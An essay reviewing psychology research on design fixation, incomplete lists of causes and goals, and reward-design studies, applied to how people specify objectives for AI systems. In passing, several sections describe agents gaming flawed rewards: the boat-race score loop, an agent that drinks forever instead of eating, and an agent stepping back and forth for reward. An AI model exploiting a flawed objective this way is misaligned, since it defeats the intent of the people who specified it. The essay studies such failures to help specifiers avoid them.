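Knowing about fixation also gives limited protection. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested 31 people at a workshop in January 2008, most of them academics who taught or studied engineering design. They asked participants to design a device for shelling peanuts quickly in places such as Haiti, without electricity. Twelve participants saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells without separating out the nuts. The researchers thought its faults should be obvious to people with graduate engineering degrees.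 Yet this group produced fewer ideas than the nine people who saw no example, reused more of the press's features, and proposed a larger share of petrol-powered machines. In a survey afterwards, participants only partly recognised how the example had affected them.

But fewer ideas may not mean narrower thinking. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) suggest that a detailed sample drawing encourages people to make detailed drawings, which takes time. They reanalysed three earlier experiments and found support in two, where people without an example recorded more ideas overall and more ideas in words alone, while people with an example elaborated theirs more. This could explain part of the peanut result, but not why petrol engines became more common.

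#### What 43 studies found together

The broadest evidence comes from *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories. But their ideas were also more novel, and tended to be better the more closely people copied the examples. Novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer and less common examples, and most when they saw a single uncommon one.

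Sio and colleagues suggest that an unusual example may lead people to explore one remote part of a problem in depth instead of moving between different parts. This would explain why their ideas are more novel but cover a narrower range. Someone who sees a coffee cup modelled on a flower might produce five unusual flower-like cups and nothing else.

This may be an excellent trade for someone inventing a product, since a company needs only one good cup. A specifier looking for pathological solutions needs coverage, meaning a list that contains a large share of the existing failure modes. Five unusual variations on one failure mode help less than five different failure modes, so for the specifier the fall in the number of categories matters more than the rise in novelty.

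The gain in novelty also depends on which examples people see. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews research on design contests and finds that when entrants can see the leading submissions, average quality is higher but originality is much lower than when they cannot. These entrants see several successful designs, whereas a single unusual example worked best in the meta-analysis. A published reward function that everyone in a field uses is surely more like a leading submission than an unusual example.

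### Why people copy

Smith explains fixation as a memory problem. A prompt can bring several answers to mind, and those a person has used recently or often block the others. Someone trying to name Australia's capital may keep thinking of Sydney and fail to remember Canberra. Each time an answer comes to mind, it also becomes more likely to come up again.

Suppose that ten ideas are equally likely to come to mind, each with a 10% chance of being next. If an example makes one of them five times as likely as each of the others, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%, and the chance of each of the others falls to 7%. The person still remembers the other nine ideas but is less likely to think of them, and thinking of the favored idea again increases the imbalance. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism would explain why telling people to avoid an example may not work.

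Another explanation is that people conform to examples unconsciously. They absorb a principle from an example and reproduce it, believing the idea is their own. This is compatible with Smith's account of memory, but it adds that people don't notice they are copying.

In *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) question how much of the copying is unconscious. Designers often divide a complicated problem into parts and reuse a known solution for one part while they work on another. A designer who has found a good water tank has little reason to invent a new one for every watering device. This copying is deliberate and reasonable, but it doesn't easily explain why designers copied the forbidden straws.

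Perttula and Liikkanen also propose a statistical explanation. If the examples include ideas that most people would have thought of anyway, people who see them can't list those ideas as their own, so their lists of new ideas will look narrower even if the examples don't affect how they think.

Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to design automatic watering devices for house plants, and showed half of them four different examples. Outside the categories in the examples, the students who saw them came up with ideas in 6 categories, compared with 13 for the other group. They did not use the examples' categories significantly more often than the other group did. Perttula and Liikkanen conclude that the examples had used up common ideas without causing unconscious conformity.

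The difference between 6 and 13 is partly due to how categories were counted. The 13 for the group without examples is its total, including categories that the examples covered. Counting every category, the two groups covered almost the same number, 12.9 and 13.0. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that examples narrowed the range of ideas people produced. With eight people in each group, it could also easily have missed a moderate increase in copying.

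How to count ideas depends on what the list is for. The examples covered about a dozen categories, so a designer who kept them and added six more would have a longer list than one who started from nothing. If a review team can keep a list of known failures beside its own, the relevant count is the number of failure modes in the two lists combined.

Several observations could separate the explanations:

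- If people reuse features deliberately, they should be able to name the source and should stop when the instructions forbid a feature.
- If recent retrieval blocks other ideas, copying should decline after a break, even with no new instructions.
- If people mistake copied ideas for their own, asking them to identify the source of each idea should reduce copying.

There is some evidence on each of the three processes. The straws count against deliberate reuse as a full explanation. For *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), Chrysikou and Weisberg recorded people thinking aloud as they designed. The participants consulted the instructions but still tended to follow flawed examples. Smith cites experiments on word puzzles in which misleading clues had less effect over time, as the memory account predicts. Perttula and Liikkanen cite a 2002 study by Joshua Landau and colleagues in which people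 copied less when they paid more attention to where ideas came from. All three processes may well contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

### Attempts to reduce fixation

Studies conflict on whether instructions can reduce fixation. People told not to use straws still put them in their coffee cup designs, and people asked for very different creatures still gave them antennae. But Chrysikou and Weisberg found that "defixating" instructions reduced fixation, including in an experiment with 60 people who worked without thinking aloud. Linsey and colleagues describe this approach as explaining an example's flaws and telling people to avoid them. Jansson and Smith did much the same with the coffee cup, so the wording alone does not obviously explain the difference. Chrysikou and Weisberg's participants were psychology students with no design training, who may have been less attached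 to the engineering in the examples.

#### A lecture on fixation

Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, tested whether learning about fixation helps people avoid it. Twelve teams of four master's students worked on the three problems from 1991, in an order that varied between teams. They had 20 minutes for each problem and were given a flawed sample with each one. Before the second session they heard a lecture on fixation, and before the third they learned a "bad ideas" method, in which people think up silly or terrible ideas, work out what makes them bad, and try to turn them into good ones.

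In the first session the teams produced 86 designs containing 76 flaws from the samples. After the lecture they produced 89 designs containing 48 flaws, a statistically significant fall (p = 0.025). After the bad-ideas training the count rose to 56 flaws in 80 designs. The results for each problem can also be compared across sessions, although different teams worked on it each time.

| Copied flaws per design | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After bad-ideas training |
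|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Students did better on all three problems after the lecture. But an hour later, results on the measuring cup problem had returned to their starting level, and results on the coffee cup problem were slightly worse. Howard and colleagues suggest that the students were tired or that the bad-ideas method took up too much time. The benefit of the lecture may also have worn off. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group skipped the method.

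The study cannot cleanly measure the lecture's effect either. No group did a second session without a lecture, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. The teams also counted their own flaws at the end of the day, when they knew what the researchers were looking for.

The failure of the bad-ideas method is less discouraging for specifiers than for designers. Howard and colleagues treated the bad ideas as a step towards good ones, and counted flaws in the final designs. A specifier looking for pathological solutions could stop at the bad ideas, because they want a list of terrible ways to satisfy the brief. The experiment did not measure whether the method produced a more varied list of bad ideas.

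#### Categories, breaks and experience

Linsey and colleagues gave ten participants the petrol-powered press along with material meant to counteract its influence, including a description of the functions the device had to perform, some analogies and a list of energy sources. Compared with people who saw only the press, this group used fewer of its features, proposed fewer petrol engines and drew on more kinds of energy. The p-values for these comparisons were between 0.08 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The increase in energy sources is also unsurprising, since this group had a list of them.

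Smith recommends taking a break and returning to the problem in a new context, although he warns that no remedy is certain to work. He also suggests alternating between working alone and working in a group. Other people can question assumptions that one person doesn't notice, but their ideas can also act as examples and block new ideas.

Nathan Crilly, an engineer at the University of Cambridge, interviewed designers at innovation consultancies about how they deal with fixation. According to *Researchers study concept of design fixation* (2015), the university's summary of the research, diverse teams, building and testing models, and facilitators who know the risks all help. Fixation is more likely when designers commit to early ideas, or when they work in places where people own their ideas and have a reason to defend them.

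Working on varied projects reminded the designers that a problem has many solutions, but their memories of failure were especially prominent and could make them stick to a few approaches known to work. The summary describes reflection on past episodes of fixation as the most effective safeguard. Interviews can show that designers value this practice, but not that it works better than other safeguards, particularly since people often fail to notice their own fixation.

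### Examples made by AI

Designers can still fixate on one precedent when they can ask a model for as many examples as they like. In the most direct test, *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 people did a visual design task with an initial example. Those who had an AI image generator fixated more on that example than people in a baseline condition, and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

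A plausible reason is that an image generator draws what its user describes. Someone already fixated on the first example will tend to describe something like it, and the generator will produce polished variations. If so, the effect should depend on how people use the tool, and asking for ten unrelated approaches might produce a different result.

AI can still make the final product look more original. In *Evaluating the Impact of Generative AI on Design Outputs and Designers' Creative Thinking* (2024), 36 people designed one advertisement with an image model and another without. Clients and online volunteers judged the AI-supported advertisements more creative and unconventional, though not more useful. These judges rated finished advertisements, while Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured the range of ideas people produced while designing. Both results can hold, because a designer who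 considers a narrow range of ideas can still produce a striking advertisement.

Work from 2026 discusses this problem more than it adds direct evidence. *FocusGen* (2026), which presents a simulated focus group for designers, warns that generative AI can make fixation worse, but cites the 2024 experiment in support. *Innovating with Generative AI* treats fixation as one of the human bottlenecks in using these systems, and its evidence on fixation comes largely from contests between human designers. The models may have a related problem with their own ideas, as *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) and *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) both argue. One experiment with 60 people and an image generator from early 2024 or before is weak evidence about a specifier who asks a current language model for sample reward functions.

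### What this may mean for objectives

None of these experiments involved writing an objective for an AI system, so applying their findings to people who write such objectives is an inference. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, note that most fixation research concerns early ideas for physical products, with few exceptions such as software design. A reward function is a formula that its writers can test and revise over weeks, which gives them chances to recover from fixation that a student given 20 minutes to design a coffee cup doesn't have.

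The first inference is that existing reward functions may determine the form of new ones. Suppose a published reward for a walking robot adds points for speed and subtracts them for energy use. Someone writing a reward for a new robot might spend days adjusting the two weights without asking whether speed and energy are the right quantities. If the published reward has no penalty for damaging the floor, the new one may well lack one too, just as the measuring cups lacked overflow devices. Specialists could be especially prone to this because the examples they read come from their own field.

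Precedent may explain why the score seemed a natural objective for the boat race. By 2016, researchers routinely used a game's own score as the reward for agents that played it, and this had worked well in many games. This explanation is only a guess, since OpenAI's account doesn't attribute the choice to precedent.

Copying a reward function can also be sensible. The meta-analysis found that closer copying tended to go with better ideas, and other people may have already trained agents on the function and corrected its worst faults. But those corrections apply only to the agents and environments they tried.

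The second inference is that lists of famous gaming cases may narrow what reviewers look for. Someone who has just read about the boat might look for other ways to collect points in a loop and pay less attention to a reward that slowly spreads a verbal habit. Tools that show reviewers past AI incidents carry the same risk. The 1993 creature study suggests that adding more cases will not help much if the cases all share a feature, such as an agent in a game with a visible score.

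Reviewers should still see the famous cases, because nobody has to imagine a listed failure mode again. The watering-device experiment shows how a list can gain from examples even when people add fewer new ideas of their own. The timing of the examples may matter more. In an earlier experiment that Perttula and Liikkanen describe, people who received examples at the start covered fewer new categories than people who received them after 20 minutes. That comparison may have the same accounting problem as their later one, but asking reviewers to write their own list before they read the famous cases takes little effort.

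## Causes and goals that people leave off their lists

Reviewers who list their own ideas before reading the famous cases can still write a short list. If they realise it is short, they can keep working or ask somebody else for ideas, but they will probably stop if they think it is nearly complete. Writing a short list and believing it is complete are separate errors, and an experiment that measures one may provide no evidence about the other.

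### A diagram with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, the branches below group its causes into categories, and a last branch often covers "all other problems". In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people's estimates change when some branches are missing.

Their best-known tree listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine faults, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it estimated what percentage of starting failures belonged to each branch. They gave 8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

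Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Omitting a cause such as ignition failure doesn't make it less likely, so the missing 39% should have moved to "all other problems" and raised it to 47%, but the group gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics also gave this branch far too little, although they presumably knew that ignition systems fail.

Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". The researchers shortened the list themselves, so the experiment is evidence only about how complete people believe a list to be, not about how many causes they would have thought of on their own. The closest equivalent in AI development is a reviewer who receives somebody else's table of risks and has to judge how much it might leave out.

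#### Three explanations

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone looking at branches for the battery and the fuel tank thinks of flat batteries and empty tanks, but the branch labeled "all other problems" brings few specific problems to mind.

The categories are also ambiguous. If the tree has no ignition branch, a person might think of a faulty ignition switch but count it as a battery problem, so they have not overlooked it. Another possibility is that people may trust the diagram. If an expert seems to have drawn it, they can reasonably assume that it shows the main causes and that anything missing is rare. Their error would then come from the misleading diagram, not from a failure of imagination.

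Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the cover story was, and looked separately at which causes people generated and how they sorted causes into categories. They found that biased availability broadly threatened estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity could add to the problem. So at least part of the effect is a real failure to think of what is missing.

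#### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a more general account, support theory, in 1994. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When people compare A with an alternative B, they judge the probability of A as:

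P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing a broad category by its parts usually increases its support, because each part reminds people of something. For the car, this means:

s(all other problems) ≤ s(starting system) + s(ignition) + s(vandalism) + s(everything else)

When the experiment's tree included the three branches by name, participants gave them and the remainder 47%, against 53% for the other branches, a ratio of 0.89. When "all other problems" covered the same causes, the split was 14% to 86%, a ratio of 0.16. As a rough estimate, removing the names cut support for the hidden causes by more than four-fifths, assuming support for the visible branches stayed the same.

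Fischhoff and colleagues also found the reverse effect: people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so more description does not always lead people to give a branch much more weight.

Support theory describes the pattern and is compatible with availability causing it. It suggests that readers will give too little weight to a line reading "other unintended behaviour" in a table of risks, even if its author meant it to cover everything else. Nobody in these experiments judged a table of AI risks, though, and a reviewer who has seen several surprising cases may give that line more weight than a car owner would.

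### Lists that people write themselves

Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma measured both errors by asking people to make lists and then estimate what was missing. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, summarises six years of this work for the US Office of Naval Research. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) returned to the subject in a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

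In the main task, people suggested ways to ease a university's parking shortage. The researchers pooled the suggestions, sorted them into groups such as new car parks, shared transport and changes to the permit rules, and collected ratings of how useful each one would be. One group was for "flaky" ideas, such as giving everyone wings. The typical participant produced two or three good ideas. Gettys puts the number of good ideas available at 20 to 30 in one place and 30 to 40 in another, so the typical list contained between 5% and 15% of them. Substantial payments for good performance made little difference.

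Participants then estimated how many good ideas they had missed, and their typical answer was between 2.5 and 5. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, a "silent" disease that the patient doesn't notice, and describes the participants as "fat and happy" when they should have felt "thin and worried".

That description may be a little strong, depending on how many of their own ideas participants considered good. Someone who has three good ideas and believes that three more exist knows that half the list is missing. But people in the laboratory's early studies listed 12 actions on average. If they considered nearly all of these good, an estimate of 2.5 to 5 missing ideas means they thought their lists were about 70% to 80% complete. Either way, they badly underestimated how much they had missed.

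#### Lists of possible explanations

The laboratory found the same two errors when people listed possible explanations, which is closer to listing causes of failure. In one task, participants saw the classes a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. On average, their lists had a 34% chance of including the right major, compared with 91% for a list of every major that was at least slightly likely.

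People overestimated how complete their lists were in every one of these experiments that measured it. In one study they were just as overconfident about lists that the experimenters had supplied, so pride in their own ideas can't be the whole explanation. In another, people became less overconfident when they had to think of further possibilities, or when a computer showed them some. Gettys concludes that poor recall causes both the incomplete lists and the overconfidence, because people who fail to recall a possibility leave it off the list and also overlook it when they judge how much is missing.

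If this is right, asking people who specify an objective whether they have thought of everything is a weak check, because they answer from the same memory they used to write the list.

#### Do experts write longer lists?

Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, cite earlier experiments in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as poor as non-experts at generating hypotheses in their own fields. But their own study had more encouraging results. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students, a problem the students knew from daily experience. With unlimited time, the students produced an average of 26 different actions each, about twice as many as people in the earlier studies had produced on a different problem.

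Expertise may not explain why the graduate students did better. In a second experiment, they still did much better than undergraduates on a problem where their knowledge should have been of little use. They also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for alternative uses of ordinary objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore leave open whether expertise helps. Specialists who write reward functions probably resemble these graduate students more than they resemble the average participant, so the figure of two or three good ideas may well be too low for them.

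Extra time produced few new ideas. The graduate students kept a log of new ideas for at least a week after the first session, and each added an average of 2.3 actions to the 30.3 (including duplicates) they already had. In another study by the laboratory, most of people's ideas after a week's rest were minor variations on their earlier ones. This suggests that taking a break from a problem helps little, at least if people return to it without a new way of looking at it. Training in how to analyse and define the problem did lead to a wider variety of actions.

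The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it came from one laboratory. Gettys acknowledged this and invited researchers who doubted his conclusions to test them on other tasks.

### People's own goals

People may leave parking schemes and car faults off their lists simply because they don't know about them. It would be more surprising if they could not list what they themselves want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested this with business students in *Generating Objectives*. They use "objectives" for the things a person hopes to achieve by a decision, but "goals" is clearer here.

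In the first study, 62 students were asked to list every goal that mattered to them in choosing a business school. They then saw a master list of 28 goals, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of the ticked goals matched something they had already listed. On average they ticked 13.6 goals, of which they had listed 6.0 and missed 7.6, or 56%.

In a second study, 70 executive students missed a similar share, 54%. The third study involved students who were still looking for summer internships. They had a week to think about their goals, got a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. The 28 who finished missed 53%.

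Many of the missed goals were important. In the second study, 35% of participants had not listed the goal they ranked highest a week later. In the third, participants rated the goals they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

Ticking boxes is easy, so people may tick goals that they do not much care about. Bond and colleagues reply that such goals would not have got high ratings. They also added a bogus goal, mentoring other employees, to the ratings for the internship study, and it averaged only 2.9. This shows that participants were paying attention when they rated goals, but the bogus goal was not on the master list, so it does not test whether they ticked too freely. On the other hand, participants were generous in matching their own goals to the master list, which makes their original lists look more complete than they were. One counted "provides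 an enjoyable environment" as the same goal as making good networking contacts.

The researchers found something similar in a company. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a new firm assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, about what it should achieve. The interviews lasted about an hour each, with prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups, and the executives could revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific goals, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. This figure is less reliable than those from the experiments, because the executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the firm wanted, but may not each have ticked all 39 goals.

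The experiments compared what people listed with what they later recognised. This measures omissions well, but not how complete people had believed their lists to be.

### Which prompts recover more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to lengthen the lists. They first reanalysed their earlier data by sorting the master-list goals into four categories, and found that people overlooked whole areas as well as individual goals. In one study, participants thought of an average of 2.60 goals in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If they had missed goals at random, they would have missed about the same proportion in every category, and the predicted averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

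In the clearest comparison of prompts, 295 business students listed their goals for an internship. They listed an average of 6.4 goals, then each got one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant goals at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

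| Request | Average number of goals added | Participants who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

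The first two rows show that participants who simply reviewed their lists mostly left them alone, while nearly nine in ten of those who read a paragraph warning that their lists were probably incomplete added something. This is indirect evidence that the two errors reinforce each other, since people search less when they have no reason to think anything is missing. But the warning also revealed what the researchers expected, so some participants may have added goals to oblige them.

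Participants rated the added goals as highly as the original ones, so the additions were not trivial, but participants may have been splitting goals they had already listed. In a separate study of 158 students, those given category headings from the start wrote more goals than those given a blank page (12.7 compared with 9.2), yet both groups missed an average of 7.9 goals from the master list. The headings made the lists more specific but no more complete. The internship figures could overstate the benefit for the same reason, because they count goals added rather than master-list goals recovered.

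In a small study, 20 doctoral students listed their goals in choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again with category headings as prompts. They listed an average of 7.25 goals at first and added 4.5 under the headings. The additions covered an average of 2.9 goals on the master list that the first lists had not, but the students still missed many others. The study had no comparison group, so the second attempt may have helped as much as the headings did.

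Seeing examples did not help students list more goals. Some of the 158 students saw four sample goals, including the school's reputation and its ranking, before they wrote their own. After adjustment for the samples, they wrote no more goals than students who started with a blank page. They also missed 10.8 goals on the master list, while the blank-page group missed 7.9. The samples may have blocked other ideas, as in Smith's account of fixation. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list before they consult a ready-made one. They also suggest that people try to double the length of their own list.

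### What an omission costs under optimisation

A student who forgets to list "near my family" may still choose a school near home, because the wish still influences the choice. An optimiser has only the objective it was given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model to work out what follows when that objective omits something. The model makes these assumptions:

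- The world has L attributes that a person values, and more of any one is always better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The system's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and increases with each of those.
- The system optimises as far as the limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in its objective. That would raise its score, so the system could not yet have reached a final state.

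#### A budget of 12

Suppose a person values three things, in amounts a, b and c, and the true value to them is √a + √b + √c. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of something adds less value than the one before. The amounts can't be negative and can't add up to more than 12. The best choice is 4 of each, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Now suppose the specifier forgets c and writes the objective as √a + √b. The even split scores 4 on this objective. The optimiser raises the score to 2√6, or 4.90, by moving all of c's resources to a and b, which then have 6 each. The true value falls from 6 to 4.90, since c now contributes nothing.

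| Amount left for c | a and b, each | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 0 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Most of the loss comes at the end. Taking the first unit from c lowers true value by 0.03, and taking the last lowers it by 0.79. A weak optimiser that stopped after the first step would have done almost no harm.

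The same arithmetic works for lists of any length if the attributes are equally important. If a list contains a fraction p of the things that matter, fully optimising for it keeps √p of the value that an even split would give. Here p is 2/3, and √(2/3) is 0.82, which is 4.90 divided by 6. Bond and colleagues' students listed between 44% and 47% of their goals, which would keep about two-thirds of the value. The square roots are an arbitrary choice, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of how much value real omissions lose.

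#### When the loss has no limit

The example loses only 18% because c cannot fall below zero and having none of it does no further damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers far worse cases. Roughly, it assumes that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimisation will eventually push true value below any given level.

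Now suppose each attribute x contributes −e^(−x) to true value, so that a shortage hurts more and more as it deepens. The even split is then worth about −0.05. Full optimisation brings the true value to about −20 if c can fall to −3, and to about −22,000 if c can fall to −10. The specifier made the same omission in both cases, and only the limit on how far c could fall was different.

An incomplete objective can still be worth optimising. If all 12 units had started in c, the true value in the square-root example would have been 3.46, and the careless optimiser would have raised it to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a content recommender, has a similar turning point. Its designers reward advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

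The model also does not explain why the attribute is missing. The human in the model knows exactly what matters but cannot give the system all of it, perhaps because some things are hard to measure. The boat race arguably involved this kind of omission, since OpenAI's researchers had not forgotten that they wanted the boat to finish.

#### Revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the example, c would then stay at 4 and the system would have nothing to improve. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a system preserve things nobody has named.

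The other remedy is to stop regularly and rewrite the objective. After c falls from 4 to 3, an extra unit of c is worth more than an extra unit of a or b, so the next objective should include it. This guarantees an improvement only if the system changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised and doesn't waste resources. The person must also notice what has changed and know how much it matters.

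Bond and colleagues' results offer some hope on that last condition, because their participants readily recognised goals that they had failed to list. Seeing c decline might remind a specifier of it as effectively as a master list would. But a specifier who believes the list is complete will probably monitor only a and b, which are both going up, and so miss the decline in c.

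## How specialists write reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people writing formulas for a learning system to maximise. Their study is therefore more direct evidence about people who specify AI objectives than the studies of internship goals, car faults or parking schemes.

The participants came from four US research universities and all knew some reinforcement learning. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Passing one in-depth course was enough to qualify for the study, so the word "specialist" overstates the expertise of some of them.

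Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. The study gave participants an hour to work this way on a small problem.

### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls between some of the squares. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

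Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the task's actual scoring with the values that one participant, P25, submitted.

| State of the agent | What the task counts | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
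| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Participants knew how the researchers would score their agents, so they could have copied the middle column as their reward function, and every algorithm on offer could have learned from it. Yet 97% of participants added extra rewards or penalties to guide the agent towards good behaviour, a practice called shaping. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

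Booth and colleagues called a reward valid for a given layout if the best strategy under it did as well on the real task as the best strategy under the plain count. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid with the two as far apart as possible. Four of those 14 came from the first 12 participants, who had a larger grid where the longest trip took 16 steps. The researchers then shrank the grid so that the longest trip took nine steps, and 10 of the remaining 18 participants wrote a valid reward.

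At least 11 people therefore wrote a reward that worked on the easy layout and failed on the hard one. The food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents may never have watched one on the hardest layout.

### Why P25's agent never eats

Under P25's reward, the best strategy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent is then always hungry, so it scores nothing on the real task.

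Some approximate arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an agent never gets thirsty while it is drinking, so that it earns 0.3 a step at the water. Now suppose it sets out for food nine steps away and the trip goes well:

- It walks nine steps, hungry but not thirsty, and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- It eats for about nine steps at 1.0 each, then gets thirsty on the next one, at −0.35, and so earns 8.65.
- It walks back nine steps, hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 each, and loses 9.
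- It drinks, and earns 0.3.

The total is 2.65 over 29 steps. An agent that spent the same 29 steps drinking would earn 8.7.

Most trips don't go that well. The chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. In the other 61% of trips the agent gets thirsty on the way, after about four steps on average, and has to turn back without eating. A failed trip earns about −4. Averaged over good and bad trips, setting out for food earns −1.4 over 17 steps, compared with 5.1 for staying at the water. (If thirst can also strike between drinks, the water is worth only about 0.17 a step, which is still better than travelling.)

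With food three steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 a step for travelling and 0.30 for staying. Going to eat is then slightly better, so a test with food this close could fail to reveal the fault.

Setting the 0.3 to zero would not have fixed P25's reward function. Staying at the water would then earn nothing, but the average trip would lose about 3.4, because the agent would still be penalized for every thirsty step on the way home. Under the plain count, staying also earns nothing, but the average trip earns about 3.9, so the agent goes to eat.

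### Rewards that suit one learner

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, and many submitted one that was worse than an earlier attempt. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called the final choice overfitted if an earlier attempt did clearly better with at least one algorithm. This was true of 15 of the 22 people (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least on the easy layout.

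An earlier reward counted as "clearly better" if it produced 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more per 200-step episode. Each final choice was compared with several earlier rewards under three algorithms, which gave many chances to find overfitting, so the 68% probably includes some mild cases. In one of the more serious cases, an early reward from participant P20 produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one algorithm, while P20's final choice produced about 0.2.

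Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, at between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical.

A good test result is evidence about the reward and the learner together. If the learner is too weak to find a pathological solution, trial and error gives the person specifying the reward no reason to look for one.

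### Misunderstanding or lack of imagination?

The way participants chose their numbers may explain the agent at the water, rather than a failure to imagine its strategy. Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and found that most (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was. P25 gave the highest number to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both, and placed the other two states by reasoning that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry". Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

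Someone who sets rewards by ranking situations rates each moment on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. A reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty looks modest, but an agent that collects it 200 times gets 60. A person who overlooks this could picture an agent standing at the water all day and still not realise that it would score well. Teaching that person how rewards accumulate might help more than asking for a longer list of strange strategies.

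Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Knox, who co-wrote the study, asks in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* whether the word "reward" is doing harm. The slides also give a simpler example of the mistake. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal square, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps. The agent can collect more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving. A penalty of 1 for every step until it arrives avoids the problem, because the total penalty is then the time taken.

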